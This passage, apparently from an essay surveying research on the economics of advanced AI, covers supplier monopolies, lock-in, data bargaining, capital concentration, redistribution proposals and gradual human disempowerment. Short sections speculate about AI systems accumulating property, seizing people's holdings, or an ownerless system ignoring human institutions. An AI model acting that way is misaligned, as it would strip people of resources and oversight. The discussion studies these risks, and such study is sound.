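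The system could prevent people from forming a separate economy even if no one intended it to. Suppose a field would earn $20,000 a year as a vegetable farm, but the system offers $50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A family that owns the field can take the money and live on it, but a family that rents the field loses its farm when the landlord accepts the offer. Even owners might have to give up land they would rather keep if property taxes rose with its price. Whether people can leave the system's economy therefore depends heavily on who owns land and energy before the system starts bidding for them.

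The owner might also deliberately keep a separate economy from developing. Suppose a million people work for the system at $5 a day, and a healthy separate economy would force the owner to pay them $20. Preventing that economy would save the owner $15 million a day. The owner could refuse to sell spare parts, deal only with people who buy from nobody else, or sell bread at a loss until the local bakers close. Competition law forbids some of these tactics, but that only helps if someone can enforce it. An owner whose system needs almost no workers has less reason to use them, although the owner may still want the land. Deliberate obstruction therefore seems most likely while human work is still worth something to the owner.

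Small human markets might survive if the owner leaves them alone. In the *Organizing Intelligence* model, large AI firms don't always drive out firms staffed entirely by people, which can survive in a niche if their managers cost less than AI managers. This is some reason to expect a village bakery to last longer than an independent steel mill. But the model doesn't include an owner who is trying to close the human firms.

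### Depending on one supplier

The longer people and firms rely on the system, the harder it is for them to leave. Suppose a hospital pays the system $1 million a year and could replace it with human staff for $3 million. The system can charge almost $3 million before the hospital would leave. Ten years later, the experienced staff have retired, nobody has trained successors, and replacing the system would cost $10 million a year. The system can then raise its price again without improving its service. Athey and Scott Morton describe the same risk for countries. A country that lets its own production lapse may find it expensive to rebuild, and it loses bargaining power over the price of imported AI.

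The supplier could also change the terms or refuse to serve someone. Refusal usually loses money, but turning away a customer who pays $100 for a job that costs $10 gives up only $90 in profit, which is little to a supplier with millions of customers. The person it refuses might lose her bank, pharmacy and job on the same day, with no competitor to turn to. The threat alone could make people drop a complaint or accept a worse contract. A supplier with political aims might be willing to lose much more money. Athey and Scott Morton mention the possibility that a dominant AI provider comes under a hostile country's control and tries to weaken its customers instead of profiting from them.

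No AI supplier has had this kind of position yet, so there is no record of how one would behave. Customers could reduce the danger by keeping an older model they can run on their own computers, or some staff who can work without AI. Both cost money every year and seem wasteful until something goes wrong, so customers with competitors will be tempted to stop paying for them.

### Bargaining together over information

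People might still have something the system needs, such as new research, reporting or records of how they do skilled work, but they would earn very little by selling it individually. Suppose a medical system would be worth $10 million less without the records of 100,000 nurses, but only $1 less without those of any one nurse. A nurse bargaining alone could get at most $1, while all the nurses bargaining together could ask for up to $100 each.

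Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining in which members of a profession or community pool their information, keep AI companies from getting it by other routes, and let a trusted representative negotiate. The representative could demand payment, limits on what the AI may do, or reports on how the company uses the data. It could also release the information gradually, and outsiders could use the unreleased part to test the AI on material it had never seen.

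Sellers who agree on terms as a group can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to state that such groups are legal. Members also need a way to estimate what their information is worth, but researchers are only beginning to develop methods that trace a model's abilities back to particular data. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a very strong cartel of workers could also harm markets.

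A more serious weakness is that withholding information, like a strike, works only if what is withheld is hard to replace. A group can't take back what a model has already learned. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to get worse if people stop producing fresh information, which would preserve the groups' bargaining power. That is plausible for local news or individual tastes, but less so for skilled work once AI does most of it, because the system would then learn from its own hospitals and factories. Bargaining over information may therefore be most useful early on, when groups could negotiate lasting rights such as a share of future revenue.

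### A benign or regulated monopolist

A monopolist doesn't have to charge as much as it can. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as to make money, and Lehr and Restrepo ask what prices such a firm should set. Their answer extends a standard formula:

(P - C) / P = M / ε

Here P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises. M is 1 for a firm that cares only about profit and 0 for one that cares only about making the economy as productive as possible. If ε is 3, a profit-maximising firm sets its price 50% above C. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy has an M of 0.5 and sets its price 20% above C.

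A firm that also wanted to protect workers from disruption would charge more at first, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers, and less once workers had time to move to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that in the long run a well-meaning monopolist should refrain from using its market power. Restrepo is on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though following this advice would cost the company money.

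Such a monopolist would avoid the expense of several companies training similar models, and it could use what it knew about its customers to charge poor people less. But customers would find it hard to tell whether it was keeping its promise, because they couldn't see its costs and would have no competitor's price for comparison. A new chief executive could also change M without asking anyone. Vincent and colleagues think a benign monopolist is unlikely because a firm would have to put aside safety and accountability to win dominance. Firms do face pressure to do that, but the claim is too strong as a general rule, since a careful firm might win through better research.

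The alternative is to treat the system as a public utility, like a water company. It would have to serve everyone on published terms, and a regulator would set its prices. In Jackson and Kanik's model, capping the price of AI at the competitive level restores the competitive result. But their model leaves out the large fixed cost of training, which is the main reason Korinek and Vipra think AI may become a natural monopoly. If training costs $1 billion and the system does 100 million jobs that each cost $10 to run, a price of $10 covers only the running costs. The regulator would have to allow a price of $20, or the government would have to pay for the training.

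A price cap also has to cover every kind of charge. Athey and Scott Morton's supplier charges each business a fixed fee for access and another fee for each unit it produces with AI. The highest fee per unit that businesses will accept is

u = h × (F / (F + a))^(1/(σ - 1)) - s

where h is what it would cost to make a unit with people instead, s is the cost of the skilled work still needed alongside AI, F is the business's other fixed costs, a is the access fee, and σ measures how easily customers switch between businesses. Suppose h is $60, s is $10 and σ is 3. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge $50 a unit. If the regulator caps that fee at $20, the supplier can add an access fee of up to three times F, and businesses will still use AI. If total income stayed the same, only a quarter as many businesses could then survive. The regulator therefore has to control both fees, and if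 it sets them too low, the supplier may have little reason to improve the system.

Utility rules usually cover what a company sells. They would not stop the system from paying a worker $5 for work that saves it $30, or from outbidding farmers for land, unless they also covered what it buys. The regulator would also need to be able to enforce the rules. A government can threaten to take over a water company because other people know how to run one. That threat would be much harder to carry out against the system if the government relied on it for its own accounts, legal advice and electricity.

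## Income from ownership and redistribution when wages fade

People who can't earn a living by working can still live on what they own, or on what owners and governments give them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (December 2025) argue that full automation would make ownership nearly the only source of income, and that ownership would become ever more concentrated. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. They think this argument, though wrong about the past, is probably right about the future.

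### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

Suppose a workshop with ten workers and ten machines produces $100 an hour. The workers get $65 and the machines' owners get $35. The owners save and buy ten more machines, but with only ten people to run them, output rises to just $112. Machines are now plentiful and workers are scarce, so the owners' income might fall to $32 an hour while the workers' rises to $80.

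If each machine could instead run by itself and earn $3.50 an hour, ten more machines would double the owners' income to $70 and leave wages unchanged. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to bring about this change.

There is good evidence that saving has limited inequality in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. It is much less certain that this effect will stop. They accept that labour's share of income could even rise if people remained essential for some important goods. Like Restrepo, they also allow that wages might be high after full automation and still be a vanishing share of all income.

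### What people own

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) gives official figures showing that the poorer half of households hold less than 3% of wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%.

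If everyone's wealth were in one fund that held every kind of capital, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. But richer people own more of the capital that AI would make productive. The wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, the poorer half hold 1%, and in 2022 about 42% of Americans had no shares. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is therefore above 0.9.

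The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house can't be used to make chips or robots, and the very rich won't bid for it as they might for a famous beach. Most of its price reflects the building, which wears out, and the advantage of living near other people. The land itself matters much less, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a home protects people from rising rents, but it doesn't give them income to buy food.

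Many of the most promising AI firms have also been private, so ordinary savers could not buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing value of secret technology, which small investors can't assess unless the firm describes it and risks losing the secret. Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching public offerings in October 2026. A public listing lets small investors buy shares, but only after private investors have gained from the fastest growth, and it doesn't help people with no savings. Larry Fink made a similar complaint in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), warning that prosperity feels distant to people outside a narrow group of owners. He runs the investment firm BlackRock, which would gain if more people bought funds.

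Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 figure is an illustration rather than a model result, but the current distribution of share ownership makes it plausible.

### How two fortunes diverge

Inequality would keep rising if some owners saved more or earned more than others. Suppose Ines and Paul each have $1 million, which returns 10% a year, and neither has a wage. Ines reinvests 80% of her return and Paul reinvests 50%, so her wealth grows by 8% a year and his by 5%. After 30 years she has $10.1 million and he has $4.3 million. Her share of their combined wealth has risen from 50% to 70%, and after a century it is 94%. In general, the ratio of her wealth to his after t years is

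(starting ratio) × ((1 + s₁r₁) / (1 + s₂r₂))^t

where s is the part of the return that each reinvests, r is the rate of return, and 1 and 2 stand for Ines and Paul. Higher returns for one owner have the same effect. If both reinvested half but Ines earned 12% and Paul 10%, she would have 72% after a century.

Fast growth would shorten this process. With the original saving habits, Ines has 64% after 20 years if returns are 10%, and 91% if they are 50%. Paul gets richer throughout, so his disempowerment is relative.

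Today, families that waste a fortune can earn another, and people without one sometimes found a successful company. Trammell and Patel expect both to end when labour earns almost nothing and AI founds the companies. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machinery and methods that make underused workers more productive.

The gap in returns might close. The rich earn higher returns partly because investigating a private company costs about the same whether one invests $10,000 or $10 million. AI could make such companies easier to value, and funds could pool small savings. Trammell and Patel also suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, or pushing private firms to list their shares. But even if returns were equal, the difference in saving would remain, and in the example that alone is enough to give Ines nearly everything.

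### Whether relative wealth matters

Ben Thompson, in a Stratechery reply to the essay, asks why anyone would need to own the robots if everyone already had all the food, clothing and services they wanted. He thinks inequality hurts people mainly because they compare themselves with others. He recalls that his first flight, at about ten, gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin, whereas anyone with a phone can now look at strangers on private jets. He adds that if envy survives automation, the preference for human-made goods should too.

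Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that a person with $10 million a year needn't mind that somebody else owns a galaxy, but he points out that someone with no income can't buy food even at low prices.

A small tax could provide that income. If output per person rose from $90,000 to $9 million, a 1% tax would give everyone $90,000 a year, and they could live well on it as long as land and energy had not become much more expensive. Thompson's argument is persuasive about living standards, provided someone collects the tax, but it doesn't address power. Mowshowitz sees nothing wrong with inequality in itself but accepts that people are often right to fear it because wealth can buy political influence. Trammell and Patel want to spread capital largely for that reason.

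### Whether human property would survive

Mowshowitz's main objection is that people might not own the capital. Trammell and Patel's argument holds only if courts protect ownership claims of any size, human owners can still make sensible decisions among far more capable minds, and AI systems own little or nothing.

Suppose the law lets AI systems hold property, perhaps because firms find it easier to deal with an agent that can own money and sign contracts. An AI that spends nothing would save a larger share of its income than any person. If it started with a hundredth of Ines's wealth and both earned returns of 50%, it would overtake her in about 67 years, without breaking a law or investing better than she did. If it earned 60% while she still earned 50%, it would need about 35 years.

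AI systems would probably invest better than people. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author argues that a fast transition creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know what to buy before people do. An index fund doesn't solve this problem because it can hold only what is for sale to the public.

Some writers want to give AIs property rights so that the AIs have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that AIs could respect one another's property and still take people's, as powerful groups have often taken the property of rich but defenceless ones. If the law forbids AIs to own anything, people keep legal ownership but may still depend on AI advisers to manage their property.

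Mowshowitz seems right that a property right is only as reliable as whoever enforces it. Ben Thompson, too, finds it odd to imagine such capable AI under the property law of 2025. But an AI system might well honour small claims, such as the title to a cottage, because doing so would use very few of its resources. It would have much more to gain from taking half the world's chips. The danger is therefore greatest for the large holdings that would give people influence.

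### Income, ownership and control

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main remedies in one model. Production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and people or software to direct it. Once AI can do all the directing, hardware becomes the scarce input, because anyone who has it can run another copy of the software. Hardware's share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares of labour and AI software fall towards zero. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour taxing hardware or spreading its ownership, and expect a tax on tokens to raise less and less revenue.

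This result depends on software becoming cheap, and a single supplier could keep it expensive. If the supplier also owned the data centres, it could report its profit as coming from software or from data centres, whichever the government taxed less. A tax on the company's whole profit would be harder to avoid than a tax on either kind alone.

A capital tax that pays for a basic income, the same regular payment to everybody, gives people money without changing who owns the capital. The payment has to grow with the economy. A fixed $12,000 a year is 13% of output per person if that output is $90,000, but only 0.13% if it rises to $9 million. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against raising the payment. In trials, people with a basic income worked only slightly less and were generally better off. No country has introduced one permanently, and the trials took place in economies that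 still depended on wages, so they are weak evidence about an economy where wages have faded.

Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does now, because an automated economy would grow mainly through saving. Suppose capital returns 25% a year, owners reinvest four-fifths of what they keep, and everyone else spends what they receive. For every $100 of initial capital, a 50% tax pays people $12.50 in the first year and a 10% tax pays $2.50. But capital grows 10% a year under the high tax and 18% under the low one. After about 23 years the low tax pays more, and by year 30 it pays $358 compared with $218. People who wanted only income might reasonably choose the low tax, although it leaves nine-tenths of all income with the owners.

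Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and use some of the money to top up small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they spend. Mowshowitz objects that very rich people in such a world might not die. A tax on land can't drive it abroad or reduce its quantity, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them could raise at most that much.

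Universal basic capital gives each person an equal stake in a fund that owns companies, so payments grow with the companies' profits. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate stakes. Otherwise people would sell their stakes to pay for needs such as an operation, and ownership would become concentrated again. But a stake that people can't sell is more like a pension than ordinary property, and it gives them control only if it comes with a vote.

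Other approaches give people an income without giving them shares. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a public fund built on oil revenue. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, asks AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformation of the economy. Signing costs a company almost nothing while such profits seem remote, so companies can agree more easily, but their promises are also less reliable. Growiec and colleagues describe a scheme called Plan A, in which governments would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so evasion would be harder than under an ordinary tax.

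People could also receive compute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute to use, sell or give away. Unlike cash, it would let a person run a small business without asking a bank for a loan. But its value would depend on the company that ran the model, which could change the terms.

None of these schemes creates a second supplier. Trammell and Patel mention a proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or perhaps only one, that governments regulate like utilities. Everyone could then own an equal share of the company that ran the economy, receive part of its profits and perhaps help elect its board. But anyone the company treated badly would still have no other supplier to turn to.

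### When AI profits could pay for a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, at a cost of about 11% of GDP. The condition is

γ ≥ (b / (Θ × (1 - c) × m))^0.66

γ is AI's productivity relative to today's automation at tasks that machines can already do, and b is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP. Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the public gets through taxes or ownership, c is the share that running costs absorb, and m stands for other features of the economy, such as how many tasks machines can do.

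Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, roughly the effective federal tax rate on American company profits, and c at 60%. AI must then be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation, or 3.2 times if the public gets a third of the income. Doubling Θ cuts the required productivity by 37%, so the first increases help most. Even with complete public ownership, AI would need to be about 1.6 times as productive as today's automation. Nayebi doesn't estimate when AI will reach these capability thresholds.

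The figure of 5.6 fails a simple check. If running costs absorb 60% of AI's capital income and the government takes 14.5% of the rest, it gets 5.8% of the total. To raise 11% of GDP, that income would have to be 1.9 times GDP, which is impossible. If the public received a third of the income left after running costs, AI's capital income would have to be 83% of GDP, which is possible but close to full automation. Better AI could still make $12,000 affordable at today's tax rate, but only if GDP roughly doubled and nearly all of it went to the owners of AI. The correction strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that the public's share matters at least as much as AI's ability.

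Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund when few companies sell AI, because their extra profits are another source of revenue. Nayebi does not treat this as an argument for monopoly. Customers would have funded those profits through higher prices, so part of each basic income payment would be their own money returned to them.

### Proposals in 2026

In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would at first pay out 5% a year, or $1,000 for each person. The bill would also create control over the companies, but an independent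 commission would hold it, managing the fund and blocking company decisions that hurt the public.

The fund's yearly payout of $350 billion is about a ninth of what Nayebi's basic income would cost. The payout might also be hard to sustain, since OpenAI's losses still exceeded its revenue, and a fund can't collect dividends from a company that is losing money. It would have to sell shares instead, which would shrink the public's stake. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a congressional study warned of possible constitutional challenges.

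Sanders compared the idea to public funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron thinks the comparison fails because AI companies are too different from the industries behind those funds. Governments usually have a claim to the oil under their land before anyone drills for it, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. A government that owned half of them would also lose money whenever it capped their prices or helped a competitor.

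President Trump has taken government stakes in companies such as the chip maker Intel. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own ideas for sharing the gains from AI, and Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that they may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) makes a more modest proposal for the period when most people still work. A surcharge on large firms' AI profits would fund a tax credit for workers who have little wealth and hold jobs exposed to AI. The surcharge would apply only when data on wages and profits showed that workers were losing out. The policy needs no new fund and exempts small firms, but a credit tied to work can't replace wages for people who no longer earn them.

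### A system abroad, or one without an owner

Most of these remedies assume that a government can enforce its laws on the system's owner. The table shows what each remedy would give people and what would happen if the government couldn't.

| Remedy | What people get | If the owner is in another country | If the system has no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax and basic income | Income | Reaches only capital inside the border | Reaches only what people still own |
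| Equal stakes in a fund | Income, and control if stakes carry votes | Works if the fund holds foreign shares that foreign courts protect | Shares in the system's company may pay nothing |
| Sanders's fund | Income, with control for a commission | Leaves out foreign companies | Fails if the system ignores the commission |
| Permits for chips and robots | Income | Covers only what companies build locally | Works only if people can stop unlicensed building |
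| Windfall Clause | Income, if the company keeps its promise | Works if the promise includes foreigners | Depends on the system's aims |
| Taxes on land and local sales | Income | Works, though prices may rise | Works only if the system chooses to pay |

Even the country where the owner lives might struggle to tax automated capital, because it can move quickly. Suppose investors have $100 billion in each of two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country will take over eight years to have twice as much capital as its neighbour. If capital returns 100%, it will have three times as much after one year. Trammell and Patel note that in 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to give up banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to its banks. A tax haven with many robots might outgrow the countries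 threatening it, which could make such threats less effective.

Other countries would mostly have to tax what happens inside their borders, such as the system's local sales, the land under its data centres, or the fees that leave the country. If local firms can't do without the system, its owner can pass much of the tax on to them or threaten to withdraw. Buying shares early may be more effective. Norway's oil fund invests abroad, so Norwegians would receive part of the profits even if no AI company were Norwegian. Poor countries can't afford to do this on a large scale, and a worldwide basic income would depend on the owner's government sending money to people who can't vote in its elections.

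In Growiec and colleagues' model, it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreigners or an autonomous AI take the income. In practice, the country can negotiate with a foreign owner's government, and the owner usually wants something from its customers. A system without an owner might have no use for anything people have. A tax on human consumption would also raise nothing from a system that spent all its income on more chips and robots. If the system respected human property, people could still tax and share what they owned, but that would be a shrinking part of the economy. Land, power stations and machines that people could run without the system would be worth more to them than shares in it.

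## What happens to people's influence over firms and governments

Every scheme for sharing the income from AI needs a government willing to run it for decades. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to function. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this reason, for firms as well as governments, even if nobody planned it and every AI system did what its owner asked.

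### The argument in steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because firms and governments depend on people's work, spending and taxes.
2. AI that works better and more cheaply than people removes much of this dependence.
3. Firms and governments then have less reason to serve people, and less to fear from displeasing them.
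4. Those who profit from AI use some of the money to shape law and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people.
5. Because the economy, the state and culture all change in the same direction, people can't use one of them to correct the others, and may lose their influence for good.

The dependence in step 1 is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies and became democracies about two generations later.

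But rulers can need people and still treat them badly, as slave owners did while depending completely on other people's work. Dependence gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive and productive, and it gives people something to bargain with if they can organise, but it doesn't guarantee them any rights. Step 1 is therefore most convincing as a claim about how badly rulers can treat people without harming themselves. A government that starves its workforce ruins itself, but with enough AI it no longer would.

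Step 2 relies on competition. A bank that has a person check every loan is slower than one that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. The law adds to the pressure to use AI, since employers must pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for AI systems. People who expect AI to take over an occupation also stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

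### Strikes, boycotts, taxes and orders

A strike works by making an employer lose money while it waits for work to resume. Suppose a dockers' strike costs a port $10 million a day, and training replacements would take 90 days. The dockers can threaten the port with a loss of $900 million. If the port could get AI-run cranes working within two days, the threat shrinks to $20 million, and the dockers may never get their jobs back. Workers also have influence without striking. Drago and Laine mention the free meals and laundry that technology companies offered programmers because good ones were hard to find. Some people also refuse to work for industries they consider harmful, but AI would give those industries capable workers who don't object.

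Boycotts would weaken more gradually. If households buy 70% of what a company sells and one household in ten boycotts it, the company loses 7% of its sales. If households buy only 5% and other companies buy the rest, it loses 0.5% from the same boycott.

A government that relies on taxes from wages and household spending loses money when people are sick, badly educated or out of work. It also needs most people to pay voluntarily, because it can't send an inspector to every home. If one AI company paid most of the taxes instead, the government could neglect schools for years with little effect on its budget, but it would risk losing most of its revenue if it annoyed the company.

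Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an unjust order or leak it. A ruler who relies on them can't treat the groups they come from too badly. AI-run police and drones would remove this limit, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped suppress it.

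These changes would not all come at once. In late 2026 an AI manager still could not run a café reliably, so no government could have handed its civil service to AI. Surveillance needs much less judgement, so a government may become better at suppressing protest while it still needs people for nearly everything else. Strikes would then be people's main protection for a time.

### Whether the economy still needs human customers

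Firms could replace everybody and still have customers, despite the common objection that unemployed people can't buy what firms make. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, of which households buy $21 trillion. If it grows tenfold and households still buy $21 trillion, their share falls from 70% to 7%. Firms, governments and perhaps AI systems buy the other $279 trillion, in the form of chips, power stations, robots and weapons. As Drago and Laine point out, the people and organisations in control would still have goals. A state might want territory, and a rich owner might want to settle Mars. All of them would want to protect their position, which could take almost unlimited resources.

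Even goals like these aren't necessary. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker. Eventually they form a closed loop, where mines and robot factories supply each other and no company in the loop depends on human customers.

Demand from firms and states might still not appear. A cereal maker can't sell cereal to a steel mill, and a data centre built to serve office workers loses business when the offices close. If wages fell faster than owners found other uses for their money, factories would stand idle. Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink dramatically in that case. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect trouble during a fast transition, though not to expect that people will stay necessary.

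People also have less influence as customers when one owner holds every firm than when there are many owners. Suppose a government taxes a thousand firms $1 million each and gives the money to households. A kettle maker that pays $1 million in tax but sells $5 million more kettles, at a cost of $2 million, comes out $2 million ahead, so it has a good reason to support the policy. An owner of all thousand firms would pay the whole $1 billion and get it back through sales, but would have used up steel and electricity to make the goods. That owner gains nothing by keeping people as customers, and would need some other reason to want them to have the goods.

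### How money shapes law and culture

Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to do the same on a larger scale. They note that the owners of most of the largest social media sites already invest heavily in AI.

Carvalho describes how a few AI companies might gain control of much of the economy with a government's help. In this scenario, a government that fears falling behind China exempts AI developers from rules on land, energy and intellectual property. It then finances the leading ones, limits competition between them and guards their models against theft, until the state and the companies are hard to tell apart. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other firms. Meanwhile, income tax revenue falls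 as people lose their jobs, so the government has to reach an agreement with the companies on how they will pay for public services, and they gain a say in its spending.

Carvalho argues that rich people would also lose their reasons to tolerate democracy. During the 19th and 20th centuries, European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and disrupted production. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and uses the income to pay for food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes nearly every step. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its house. Unlike a feudal lord, who depended on his peasants, the family would need neither workers nor customers, and the government would have no transactions to tax.

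Carvalho presents this as a worst case rather than a forecast. The part about a few dominant companies depends on advanced AI staying expensive, and he accepts that cheap models such as DeepSeek's make that less likely. The part about elites doesn't depend on AI's cost, but it assumes that very few of them would object on principle or see an advantage in siding with the public.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues reason that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a harmful one could outlast the people it harmed. Nobody has yet shown that this happens on any scale. People who get most of their news through AI may not learn about changes they would have opposed, which seems a less dramatic but more likely problem.

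### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine call their version of the problem the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than one would expect. They think governments and companies invest in people because people either produce something or can threaten their hold on power. A government that can sell oil needs a productive population less. Governments and companies that lived on income from AI would be in a similar position. Parents might still want human teachers, for instance, but the government would no longer earn anything by paying for schools.

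Drago and Laine expect AI income to have a stronger effect than oil income for two reasons. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, while a state with advanced AI might not. Oil also runs out, so the rulers of oil states have some reason to develop other industries.

However, the outcome depends heavily on the rulers. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain generosity like Oman's by the threat of revolt, which gave rulers a reason to buy support. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from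 a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

### What the research on oil shows

The best-known evidence is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which covers 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and adjusted for income, religion and the country's score five years earlier. He estimated that oil alone lowers the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people for the same revenue and earns governments much less.

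Ross also tested possible explanations, including taxation. Countries that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic, and accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So the link between taxation and representation seems real but explains only a modest part of oil's effect. The link also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect.

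Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Kuwait differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested that countries became less so.

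Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Ross was defending his own earlier result, but the explanation is plausible, and the difference after 1980 remained when they compared each country only with itself over time.

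Their result suggests that oil strengthens autocrats only when the government gets the money. If a private company kept nearly all the profits from AI, the government would be poor and dependent on the company, which is closer to Carvalho's scenario than to an oil state. If the government taxed those profits heavily and paid everybody an income, it would become more like an oil state, and citizens who used to fund it would live on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by relying more on a government that had less reason to listen to them.

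Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has put much of the money into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. A VoxEU column attributes this to Norway having been a full democracy long before it found oil, and notes that the central bank manages the fund, which distances it from politicians. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares 12 countries that found oil with similar countries that didn't. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been strongly democratic beforehand did not. Guyana's institutions were much weaker than Norway's when it struck oil, but *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that its politics have not changed in the way the resource curse predicts either.

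Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general. According to Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, there is better evidence for the narrower claim that it helps autocrats stay in power. If wealth from advanced AI has similar effects, it would entrench autocrats who have access to it but pose less of a threat to established democracies. Democracies may be less safe than this comparison suggests, because oil states still depend on their people. Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and Norway's army and ministries still needed them. No oil state has been able to do without its people altogether, so the evidence from oil doesn't show what would happen if a government could.

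### One system instead of many

Kulveit and colleagues mostly have in mind an economy of many competing AI systems. A single dominant system would make some of the dangers they describe worse and others easier to handle.

When several companies supply AI, a minister who distrusts one company's advice can ask another's model, and a government can move its tax records to a different supplier. Powerful companies also want different things, so they lobby against one another and support different parties. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on this kind of rivalry to get competition laws passed. If one owner controlled the only AI system, there would be much less rivalry, and officials who fell out with the owner would have no other supplier.

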